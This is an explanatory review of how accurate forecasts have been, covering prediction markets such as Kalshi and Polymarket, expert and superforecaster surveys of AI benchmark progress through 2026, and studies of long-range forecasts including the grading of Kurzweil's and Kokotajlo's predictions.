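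In 24 races for the House of Representatives, the model from FiveThirtyEight, a political analysis site, scored 0.192 and Kalshi scored 0.241. Kalshi had opened those markets only six days before the election, and they drew less than $250,000 in total. Kalshi's early COVID-19 markets were also thinly traded, averaging about $8,000 each, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026). One gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level. A week later, the Omicron variant arrived and cases passed that level.

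Researchers disagree about whether limits on bets help. In Crane and Strumpf's comparison, PredictIt, a small market that let each person stake at most $850 on a contract, scored 0.219 on the presidential race, worse than the markets without limits. But *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports a study by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets from the same election cycle, in which PredictIt did best, ahead of Kalshi at 78% correct and Polymarket at 67%. Those percentages are the share of markets that leaned the right way, and the platforms did not all list the same questions. Crane and Strumpf's comparison is therefore fairer, although it covers fewer contests.

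The evidence on economic figures is mixed. Crane and Strumpf cite research from 2026 that found Kalshi at least as accurate on inflation and unemployment as Bloomberg's survey of economists. Lehmann cites a 2023 study in which a crowd of forecasters beat a tool that estimates the chances of interest-rate changes from futures prices.

Prediction markets may not need real money to be accurate. Hypermind (2026), which runs a play-money market, found that its own prices were about as accurate and well calibrated as those of the real-money markets Polymarket and Kalshi. Hypermind has an obvious interest in that result, though it used matched methods.

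There is still little evidence on whether Polymarket or Kalshi is more accurate than Metaculus. Manifund's *Comparing forecasting platform accuracy* describes a project that matched questions across Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold. At its last update, the project had found only 43 questions with comparable settlement criteria and was not ready to report results. Asterisk also found too few shared questions to compare the real-money markets with Manifold or Metaculus.

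An Asterisk article tested whether money makes markets more accurate, using thousands of potentially useful Kalshi and Polymarket questions from January 2024 to March 2026. Among the roughly one quarter of markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate. Among shorter markets, the relationship was not statistically significant. The writer, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, now runs an AI forecasting company that competes with the markets, but had been hopeful about them for years.

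### The boom and what people bet on

The legal obstacle that kept the Foresight Exchange on play money is largely gone in the United States. Kalshi won a court case against the federal futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and began listing election contracts in October 2024. Monthly trading across the industry grew from about $1.2 billion in early 2025 to over $20 billion by January 2026, as The Nation (2026) reported. By then, Polymarket and Kalshi were together worth over $30 billion.

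Most of that money is bet on sport. Asterisk estimates that sport makes up about 90% of Kalshi's trading, and that sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's. Technology accounts for very little. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), product launches fall into Polymarket's "Other" category, along with celebrities and internet jokes.

Asterisk found a few dozen markets on AI, with $25 million in trading, mostly about which company would have the top model on a given date. Kalshi runs a weekly market on the best AI and settles it by a public vote on chatbot answers. That may entertain bettors, but it would be little use to a company choosing a supplier or a government writing a rule. Alexander similarly complained on Astral Codex Ten that the questions he most wanted answered, such as whether building ever larger models will lead to AGI, were missing because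 they are distant, conditional or hard to settle. He proposed, among other remedies, letting users write questions on the real-money sites, as they do on Manifold.

### Gambling and inside information

The boom has embarrassed some of the people who argued for prediction markets. Alexander called most of the trading degenerate gambling and accepted some of the blame, since he had promoted the idea. In his defense, he said nobody in 2021 could have expected the US government to keep restricting sports betting while letting prediction markets offer it freely. Kahn reported in *Prediction Market Insiders Worry Sports Betting Could Undermine the Industry's Credibility* that people at Manifest, a yearly forecasting festival in Berkeley, worried in 2026 that sports contracts could discredit the whole industry.

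The best defence of the gamblers is that their losses pay for the information. Wall St and Main's *WTF Is Going On* argues that well-informed traders need losers to win from, and that a commercial market mostly finds them among gamblers. Crane and Strumpf's data fit this, since people who traded once had the lowest returns and those with over 5,000 trades had the highest. Hanson preferred that the money come from a company or funder that wants an answer. In Overcoming Bias' *Prediction Markets “Fail” To Mooch*, he described such a market as an information prize and contrasted it with sites that rely on hobbyists to work for fun.

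Gambling might also bring in people who later trade on serious questions, but there is little sign of this so far. Asterisk calculated that trading on potentially useful questions peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 election and had since slipped to about $466 million, while the whole industry grew enormously. Sports betting may improve the accuracy of prices only on sport.

Insider trading divides people more sharply. Alexander argued that it should only make prices more accurate, which hurts other traders but helps readers. For instance, someone who bet $32,000 on the capture of Venezuela's president just before a secret American operation may have given the public an early warning, or may just have been lucky.

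A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that insiders sometimes control what happens. Someone who can profit by making an unlikely event happen may do so, and the market then predicts correctly only because it paid for the change. As a joke, Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an investor call by reading out words that people had bet he would say. In a more serious case, a respected map of the war in Ukraine briefly showed Russia holding a town it had not taken, just before bets that depended on the map were settled. The institute that publishes the map called the change unapproved and dismissed an employee.

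Alexander's argument also doesn't account for outsiders who may stop trading because they expect to lose to people with inside knowledge, which would make the market thinner. Technology questions are especially prone to this, because an AI company's staff know about its next model before anyone else and help decide when to release it. But people who read the price may care more about learning the release date than about whether the bet was fair.

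The platforms have moved towards the critics. In June 2026 ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) described them racing to curb insider trading. Tarek Mansour, the head of Kalshi, maintains that open records of trades help to expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the American stock market, is watching contracts on company earnings in particular (Stephanie, 2026, *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading*).

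The law on sports contracts is also unsettled. Contracts on a federally regulated exchange come under commodities law, so people can bet on sport in states such as California and Texas, which have not legalised sports gambling. State governments are fighting this. By October 2026 the industry faced petitions to the Supreme Court, an inquiry in the House of Representatives and a CFTC review, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Markets Under Federal Scrutiny* (2026). A ruling against sports contracts would remove most of Kalshi's business and much of the money that keeps its smaller markets open.

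## How accurate have forecasts of the next year or two been?

Little prediction-market money is bet on technology questions, so most of the evidence about near-term technology forecasts comes from contests and surveys. Nearly all of that evidence is about AI.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, started a contest to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. Forecasters on the site Hypermind competed for $5,000 a question. One benchmark was MATH, the competition problems that Barnett and Besiroglu later included in their bet. The best score when the contest began was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but Google's model Minerva had scored 50.3% by then.

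Google published that score on the day the question settled, as Steinhardt (2022) notes in *AI forecasting one year in*. If it had waited a day, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. But the date can't explain all of their error, because they also expected a best score of 57.1% on the MMLU exam questions, and it was about 68%. AI improved more slowly than they expected on only one benchmark, which tested whether it could recognise images that someone had altered to fool it.

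More skilled forecasters did not do much better. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 score on the MATH benchmark, and Minerva's score in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

The forecasts for June 2023 were closer. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, ranked Metaculus and his own forecasts about equal, followed by the AI experts and then the superforecasters in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, with Hypermind last. He was grading his own forecasts, used only two benchmarks, and had to guess how the tournament forecasts would turn out because they were for 2024.

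The 2024 results supported his ranking of the tournament's two groups. The experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that AI reached on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of long-text comprehension. The superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

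At the end of 2024 the AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over the following year, and 421 answered. It recruited them mainly through posts on X and its monthly newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. These views are fairly common among people who work on AI safety, but much less common elsewhere.

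| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software bugs | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
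| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating | Low | 60% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risks | Medium | 30% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its rating for AI acting autonomously | Low | 65% | Yes |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
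| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for benchmarks were good overall, though the FrontierMath result makes them look better than they were. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open, and o3 scored about 24%, far above the previous best of 2%. The median forecast was around 30% below the outcome among people who answered before the announcement and around 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, so the errors largely cancelled out. The 24% was also OpenAI's own measurement, while the final figure came from Epoch, whose best measurement of o3 was 18.7%.

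Some forecasters underestimated Cybench scores because they expected AI companies to avoid publishing high ones, since a model that is good at hacking competitions would attract scrutiny. Others thought the tasks were hard and did not extrapolate the existing trend. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high because people expected the score to climb close to 90%, as benchmark scores often do once they start rising quickly.

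Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Across the seven questions with numerical answers, just over 77% of these ranges contained it. That is good calibration, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the 906 ranges covered only seven outcomes. The figure was 87% for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, but only 58% for revenue.

### Revenue, risk and public concern

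Revenue was the survey's least accurate forecast, mostly because sales grew faster than people expected and partly because of the outdated starting figure. Some people may also have forecast total sales for 2025 instead of the annualised rate in December, which is much higher when sales are growing fast. Of the 33 written explanations, Epoch AI found that nine clearly referred to the annualised rate and two to the whole year, while 22 were too vague to tell.

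Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey overall, forecast about $17 billion. In a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she recalls misreading the question in this way, and total revenue in 2025 did come close to her figure. But she then realised she must have multiplied the starting figure by the growth she expected, which would give an annualised rate however she read the question. Her mistake was therefore expecting revenue to triple.

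The median forecasts for OpenAI's risk ratings had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%, though they covered only three questions, too few to judge the forecasters by. The biggest error was on biological, chemical and nuclear risks. Many forecasters doubted that AI could help experts develop novel threats, and they were right as far as Epoch AI's writer knows. But OpenAI's rules also called for a high rating if a model could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known threat, and GPT-5.2 appears to have met that condition.

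The forecasters also expected too much public concern. A few thought more than 5% of Americans would name technology as the country's main problem, because of job losses and worries about safety, but fewer than 1% did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasts about the wider world were worse partly because people had less good data to extrapolate from.

### Short and long timelines

People with short and long AI timelines forecast the benchmarks about equally well. On a leaderboard where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 averaged −0.01 and the rest averaged 0.06, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those with short timelines tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still have a long timeline because they think benchmarks reveal little about real work. Epoch AI identifies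 this view of benchmarks as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades.

Accurate benchmark forecasts don't show that forecasters are right about when human-level machines will arrive if people who expect them later forecast the benchmarks just as well. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* observes that the respondents were about right on benchmarks, which on a naive reading would put human-level machines on track for their median date of 2030.

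The AI Futures Project staff who chose to be named did well. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo answered before o3 and ranked eighth among the 138 people who did so. Lifland, who decided how the questions settled and chose the scoring method, kept his rank anonymous.

### The expert panel

The AI Digest's respondents were volunteers who already followed AI closely. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited a broader group for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed people regularly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including much-cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. The Institute also asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. The experts took the surveys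 seriously, spending a median of 44 minutes on each.

Forecasts have nevertheless greatly underestimated progress on benchmarks. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. By September 2026 the best score was 94% (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

In late 2025 the median expert forecast that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% weeks after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. It solved five of the 15 problems. One reader pointed out that earlier models had together solved three, though none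 had solved more than one, so AI had improved less than the scores suggest.

METR's time horizon had also almost reached the panel's year-end forecast by May 2026. In April, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

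These three misses are correlated, because faster AI progress than the panel expected would make all three forecasts too low. That makes them closer to one large error than to three separate ones. The panel may still be well calibrated on questions that depend less on how fast AI improves.

### Why the forecasts for 2026 were too low

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours and a member of the LEAP panel, reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in October 2026. In August 2025 he had expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025. He had forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, and he puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, higher than the Institute's figure for GPT-5.2. Both his forecasts were higher than most people's.

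Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. His forecasts were often about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster one continued. He had also been thinking in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Using odds makes his second point more exact and keeps a forecast from passing 100%. FrontierMath's best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, so the odds of solving a problem rose about 34-fold, from 0.02 to 0.69. Another 34-fold rise in 2026 would bring the odds to 23, a score of 96%. Starting from Epoch's 18.7% for o3 instead gives only a threefold rise in 2025 and a forecast of 67% for the end of 2026. The right forecast depended on treating o3's sudden jump as part of the trend instead of a one-off.

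Forecasters who had done well in 2025 also guessed too low. Cotra had been too optimistic on nearly every benchmark in the AI Digest survey, but in January 2026 she forecast about 80% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, which had proved too low by September. Her forecast was still much closer than Todd's from five months earlier. So differences in who was forecasting can only partly explain why forecasts were good in 2025 and too low in 2026.

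Some forecasts of AI's wider effects were too low and others too high, as in 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the total reached $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* put the largest company's revenue at only $38 billion in September, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

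Todd also says people underestimated AI use at work, because most expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025 and the figure was 5.7%. But Murphy and colleagues note that the panel saw a starting figure of 2% for late 2024, while a later version of the same study implies about 4.1%. If Todd's figures use the same measure, people overestimated the growth in use even though they underestimated its level, because they expected it to double and it rose by about 40%.

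The AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey in January 2026, which added questions on how much AI speeds up research. Its questions are about the end of the year, so the forecasts do not have final grades yet. That month, Cotra forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have $110 billion in annualised revenue in December, with a 20% chance of more than $300 billion.

### A famous problem in mathematics

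The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. A median of 2054 leaves some room for an early solution, but not much for one within two years.

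The LEAP panel answered a similar question in August and September 2025. Its experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030 (*Wave 2*, 2025). Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

The experts who gave low figures noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Some thought that today's kind of AI could apply known techniques but not invent the new concepts these problems needed. Many also mentioned that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, so part of their doubt was about how the question would be settled. Those who gave high figures often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving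 one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. The problem was later identified as Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI published a solution first, about 20 months after he spoke.

### Which group came closest?

Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the slowest and AI experts as somewhat better, but the differences are mostly small compared with the error the groups shared.

| Question | Public | Superforecasters | Experts | Todd | What happened |
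|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Chance that AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027 | about 10% | about 10% | 10% | 7% | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score in 2030 | 50% | – | 75% | 97% | 94% by September 2026 |

Superforecasters seem to have caught up with the experts. In the 2022 tournament, they assigned less than half the probability that experts did to the benchmark scores AI went on to reach. In spring 2026, their median date for AI reaching an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Skill at forecasting world politics apparently did not make up for knowing little about AI, but skilled forecasters may revise their views quickly once they have followed a subject for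 a while.

Company leaders were the main group that expected too much. Todd thinks they were only a little too optimistic, and that what they predicted would happen within six months mostly took six to 18 months. The anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger gives a harsher assessment of bold public predictions, including several by company leaders, in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Of the five that had settled by September 2026, it marked four wrong and one right, the prediction of an IMO gold medal. The wrong ones included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and OpenAI head Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

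The Ledger collects the most attention-grabbing predictions and counts anything late as a miss, while Todd treats a one-year delay as a small error. Todd's standard is more useful for deciding whether to prepare for a development at all, and the Ledger's is more useful for preparing by a particular date.

The experts disagree most with company leaders about AGI, which several leaders expect between 2026 and 2029. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to the 2030 scenario closest to those claims. The Forecasting Research Institute revised this after titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* model, found an error in how it had interpreted the answers, according to a comment on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The question had asked people to predict how the panel itself would describe progress in 2030, so the 23% was not simply the chance of rapid progress.

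## How accurate are forecasts more than two years ahead?

It is too early to score most of the forecasts these communities have made about the more distant future. For example, the biological anchors report and LessWrong's August 2020 thread both had median dates around the middle of the century. The evidence on longer forecasts comes from resolved questions on PredictionBook and Metaculus, and from a few older written predictions that included dates.

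### Three comparisons

In 2020 a LessWrong writer called niplav tested whether forecasts are less accurate the further ahead they are made. niplav collected about 45,000 forecasts each from PredictionBook and Metaculus, all on yes-or-no questions that had been settled, and compared near and far forecasts in three ways. The longest-range PredictionBook forecast was made more than ten years before its question was settled, and the longest-range Metaculus forecast nearly four years before.

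| Comparison | Metaculus | PredictionBook |
|---|---|---|
| Between forecasts: every forecast counts separately, whatever the question | Far ones slightly worse | Far ones slightly better |
| Between questions: questions that took long to settle against quick ones | No clear difference | Long ones slightly better |
| Within one question: early forecasts against late ones | Early ones worse | Early ones worse |

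The answers differ because people ask different kinds of questions about the near and the far future. Suppose forecasts of a close by-election have a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.24 a month ahead and 0.20 the day before, while forecasts of whether Switzerland will join the European Union within five years score 0.04 at the start and 0.01 near the end. Both forecasts improve as the date approaches, but the five-year forecast still scores much better than the one made the day before the by-election. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

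Comparing forecasts made at different times on the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but scores can still improve just because less time remains. Suppose an earthquake has a 50% chance of striking a region in a given year. If none has struck by the start of December, the chance for the rest of the year is only about 6%, so a forecaster can be much more confident, and score much better, without having learned anything about earthquakes.

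The first version of niplav's study reported that Metaculus forecasts were clearly more accurate the further ahead they were made. Nuño Sempere of Samotsvety tried to reproduce this and instead found a very weak tendency for longer-range forecasts to be less accurate. niplav had grouped the forecasts by how far ahead they were made and correlated the groups' average scores with that distance, which throws away most of the information. With only two groups, the correlation would always be perfect, because a straight line runs through any two points. niplav accepted that the flaw was fatal and rewrote nearly all of the study.

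Another reader pointed out that the Metaculus "forecasts" were snapshots of the community prediction, up to 101 for each of 557 questions, so the sample was much smaller than it looked. Metaculus later gave niplav its full records, which covered nearly twice as many questions, and the main findings held up. Before running the new analysis, niplav recorded predictions of its results, which were less accurate than random guessing.

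niplav also estimated how far ahead forecasts stop being better than always saying 50%. On Metaculus the answer was 3.6 years with one type of curve and 75 days with another. On PredictionBook it was 18 years or less than a day. The two curves fitted the data almost equally well, so these estimates mostly reflect the choice of curve.

### Things happen less often than people expect

The forecaster Charles Dillon studied this question in 2021 for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism. He used 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts, 1,369 of them made more than five years ahead. Like niplav, he found that longer-range forecasts had better Brier scores, with 0.140 for those more than five years ahead and 0.162 for those within one year.

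People overestimated the chance that the answer to a question would be yes, and the error grew the further ahead they forecast. Metaculus's community prediction was well calibrated within a year of a question's resolution but had the same bias further out. Even PredictionBook users with more than 100 forecasts made this error.

Dillon fitted a correction for each distance to half of the data, using only people with at least 25 forecasts. Applied to someone who says 60%, his formulas give:

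| Distance | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 55% |
| 1 to 3 years | 44% |
| 3 to 5 years | 45% |
| More than 5 years | 41% |

He advised using the formulas with caution, because the corrected forecasts beyond a year were still not very well calibrated. He thought the error arose because most questions ask whether something new will happen, and people may neglect how rarely that occurs. He had noticed that he was reluctant to give a probability below 10% to anything that sounded plausible and had years to happen.

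### Metaculus at one, three and five years

In 2023 Vasco Grilo, who writes on the EA Forum, calculated Brier scores for Metaculus forecasts at fixed times before the questions resolved. His table covers the community prediction and the Metaculus Prediction, a weighted forecast that the site has since retired.

| Time before settling | Questions | Metaculus Prediction | Community prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
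| None | 1,710 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.106 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.109 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.111 | 0.145 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.104 | 0.133 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.182 | 0.278 |

The scores at three years look surprisingly good, but each row covers a different set of questions. Grilo noticed that questions that stayed open longer settled as yes less often, which makes a good score easier to get. If one question in ten settles as yes, someone who always says 10% scores 0.09 without knowing anything else. The community's five-year forecasts scored worse than always saying 50%, but they covered only eight questions.

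Forecasts about AI were less accurate. The community prediction, a plain median of the forecasts, scored 0.254 on 13 AI questions one year before they settled, no better than always forecasting 50%. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107 on the same questions, so the individual forecasts contained useful information that was lost in the median. Only one AI question had a forecast from three years before it settled.

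Metaculus objected to Grilo's broader claim that its community did little better than chance on AI. Grilo had relied on a score of 0.237 from only some of the site's AI questions. On all 64 that had resolved, the community scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.182. A score of 0.207 is also better than it sounds, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects to score about that on an event with a 29% chance of happening. In a simulation that assumed the community was perfectly calibrated, it scored worse than 0.207 on these questions nearly a quarter of the time.

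Metaculus's forecasters did better when the answer was a number or a date. The staff scored 88 AI questions of this kind by treating each probability curve as a long series of yes-or-no forecasts ("Will the answer be below 10? Below 11?") and averaging the Brier scores. The community scored 0.096, better than the 0.172 a forecaster would have got by spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range.

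The scores are fair evidence that the community forecasts well in general, but they don't show that its forecasts were accurate years ahead. They average over a question's whole life, including the final weeks, when the answer may be almost obvious.

### Questions that settle early

Long-range questions also skew the record of settled forecasts toward yes, and more data won't fix this until their deadlines pass. Suppose somebody wrote 100 questions at the start of 2020 about whether various things would happen by 2030. By the start of 2026, only the questions about events that had already happened would have settled, all as yes.

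Suppose 100 questions, opened at the start of 2020, each ask whether a different event will happen within ten years. Each event has a 40% chance, spread evenly over the decade, and a perfect forecaster says 40% on every question. By the start of 2026 about 24 events have happened, and only those questions have settled. The perfect forecaster's Brier score on them is 0.36, where lower is better, and always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. A reckless forecaster who said 90% on everything scores 0.01. Once all the questions have settled in 2030, the perfect forecaster will have 0.24 and the reckless one 0.49.

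Some of the problem remains after 2030. The questions about the 60 events that never happened will have stayed open for the full ten years, while the other 40 will have settled after about five years on average. If the forecasts are sorted by how long they took to settle, the perfect forecaster will score 0.16 at ten years and 0.36 at shorter distances, so accuracy will appear to improve with distance. The perfect forecaster will also appear to have badly overestimated the chance of yes at ten years, since none of those events happened.

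niplav and Dillon both measured distance up to the day a question actually settled, and both of these patterns appear in their results. Early settling could therefore explain part of what they found, though not necessarily all of it. A question about who will win an election can't settle years early, and PredictionBook has many of that sort. A safer method is to group questions by their deadline, wait until it has passed, and score every forecast made a given number of years before it.

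### Older forecasts that nobody can judge

Researchers could grade predictions from decades ago instead of waiting for new ones to resolve. Luke Muehlhauser tried this for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far to trust its own ten-year forecasts. He reported in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he had learned little of value, even after commissioning a new study.

Some of the old forecasts were clear enough to check. One from 1972 said that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. But a 1964 forecast said that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast must be. Another from the same year expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Given how the internet grew, that could have come true in any of several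 decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions.

Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources for the true figure disagreed substantially, and one of them counted from age 15. The old forecasters rarely gave probabilities. Muehlhauser found no simple baseline to compare their forecasts with, such as an extension of the existing trend, and often no sign that anyone had planned to check the results.

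Philip Tetlock's early research on political experts avoids most of these faults, because he wrote the questions so that they could be scored. When he published his results in 2005, few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. Accuracy had fallen towards chance for forecasts three to five years ahead, although Muehlhauser thought the decline was smaller than people usually suggest.

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analyses forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock calls it surprising that the specialists could still tell likely proliferators from other countries 25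 years ahead.

This is probably the best evidence that anyone can forecast so far ahead with skill. However, the researchers chose things that seldom change so that the forecasters would have a reasonable chance of success, and AI is much harder to forecast.

### Grading Ray Kurzweil

Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) predicted the technology of 2009 and 2019 in enough detail for others to grade. Stuart Armstrong split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements for *Assessing Kurzweil* and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false.

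Nine LessWrong volunteers rated 42% of Ray Kurzweil's predictions true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through the website Youtopia, rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Kurzweil had counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct, and his admirers quote that 86% figure.

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019. The 34 volunteers, who included Daniel Kokotajlo and Zvi Mowshowitz, rated about 24% of the statements true or weakly true and half of them plainly false. So the share that came true fell from between 30% and 42% at ten years to about 24% at twenty.

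The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they rated false. Most of these were about virtual reality, such as three-dimensional images in routine phone calls. The statement they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. One reader thought Kurzweil had done much better on software than on hardware and biology. Kurzweil expected neural networks to be in wide use, which few people did in 1999, but he also expected computer chips made of carbon nanotubes.

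Some readers suspected that Kurzweil was right about what would happen but wrong about when. One gave a 15% chance that he was ten years early, and a 25% chance that he expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does. Grading the same statements again in 2029 and 2039 would test both ideas. The results could still mislead, since two of the false statements, that most teaching and most meetings would be remote, came true in 2020 because of the pandemic.

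Armstrong thought that even 30% accuracy was far better than chance for predictions as specific as Kurzweil's. When a reader asked what accuracy chance would give, nobody had a good answer. The score also depends on how the grader divides the text into predictions. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Graded as two predictions, this gives one failure and one success, although the success required no foresight.

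### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. He wrote a history of 2022, then one of 2023 that assumed the first had come true, and continued in the same way to 2026. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

In *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), a LessWrong reader graded 35 of Kokotajlo's claims about 2022 to 2024. Nineteen were right, nine were ambiguous or partly right, and seven were wrong. Seven of the nine claims about 2022 were right, but only seven of the sixteen about 2024. The technical claims were more accurate than those about society, and Kokotajlo tended to underestimate AI.

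The grader especially admired the claim that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A commenter noted that xAI's Grok-2 had used about 3 × 10²⁵. The worst misses included the story's predictions that new factories would end the chip shortage and that excitement about AI would fade in 2024, though another commenter thought the second prediction was exactly right.

The grading took about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and changed in places after Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, looked at it. But the individual correct predictions are easy to check. In the story, developers in 2025 care less about making models bigger and more about letting them run longer before answering, and useful AI assistants arrive in 2026.

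Kokotajlo reviewed his misses in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He had expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate territories for the left, the right, China and Russia, and thinks he was probably wrong. He had also expected developers to build AI agents by training language models on games, especially *Diplomacy*, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, but they mostly used mathematics, programming and web research. Scott Alexander, his co-writer on *AI 2027*, adds in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that two events came earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted. In 2022, the United States restricted chip exports to China, which he had expected in 2024, and AI beat people at *Diplomacy*, which he had expected in 2025.

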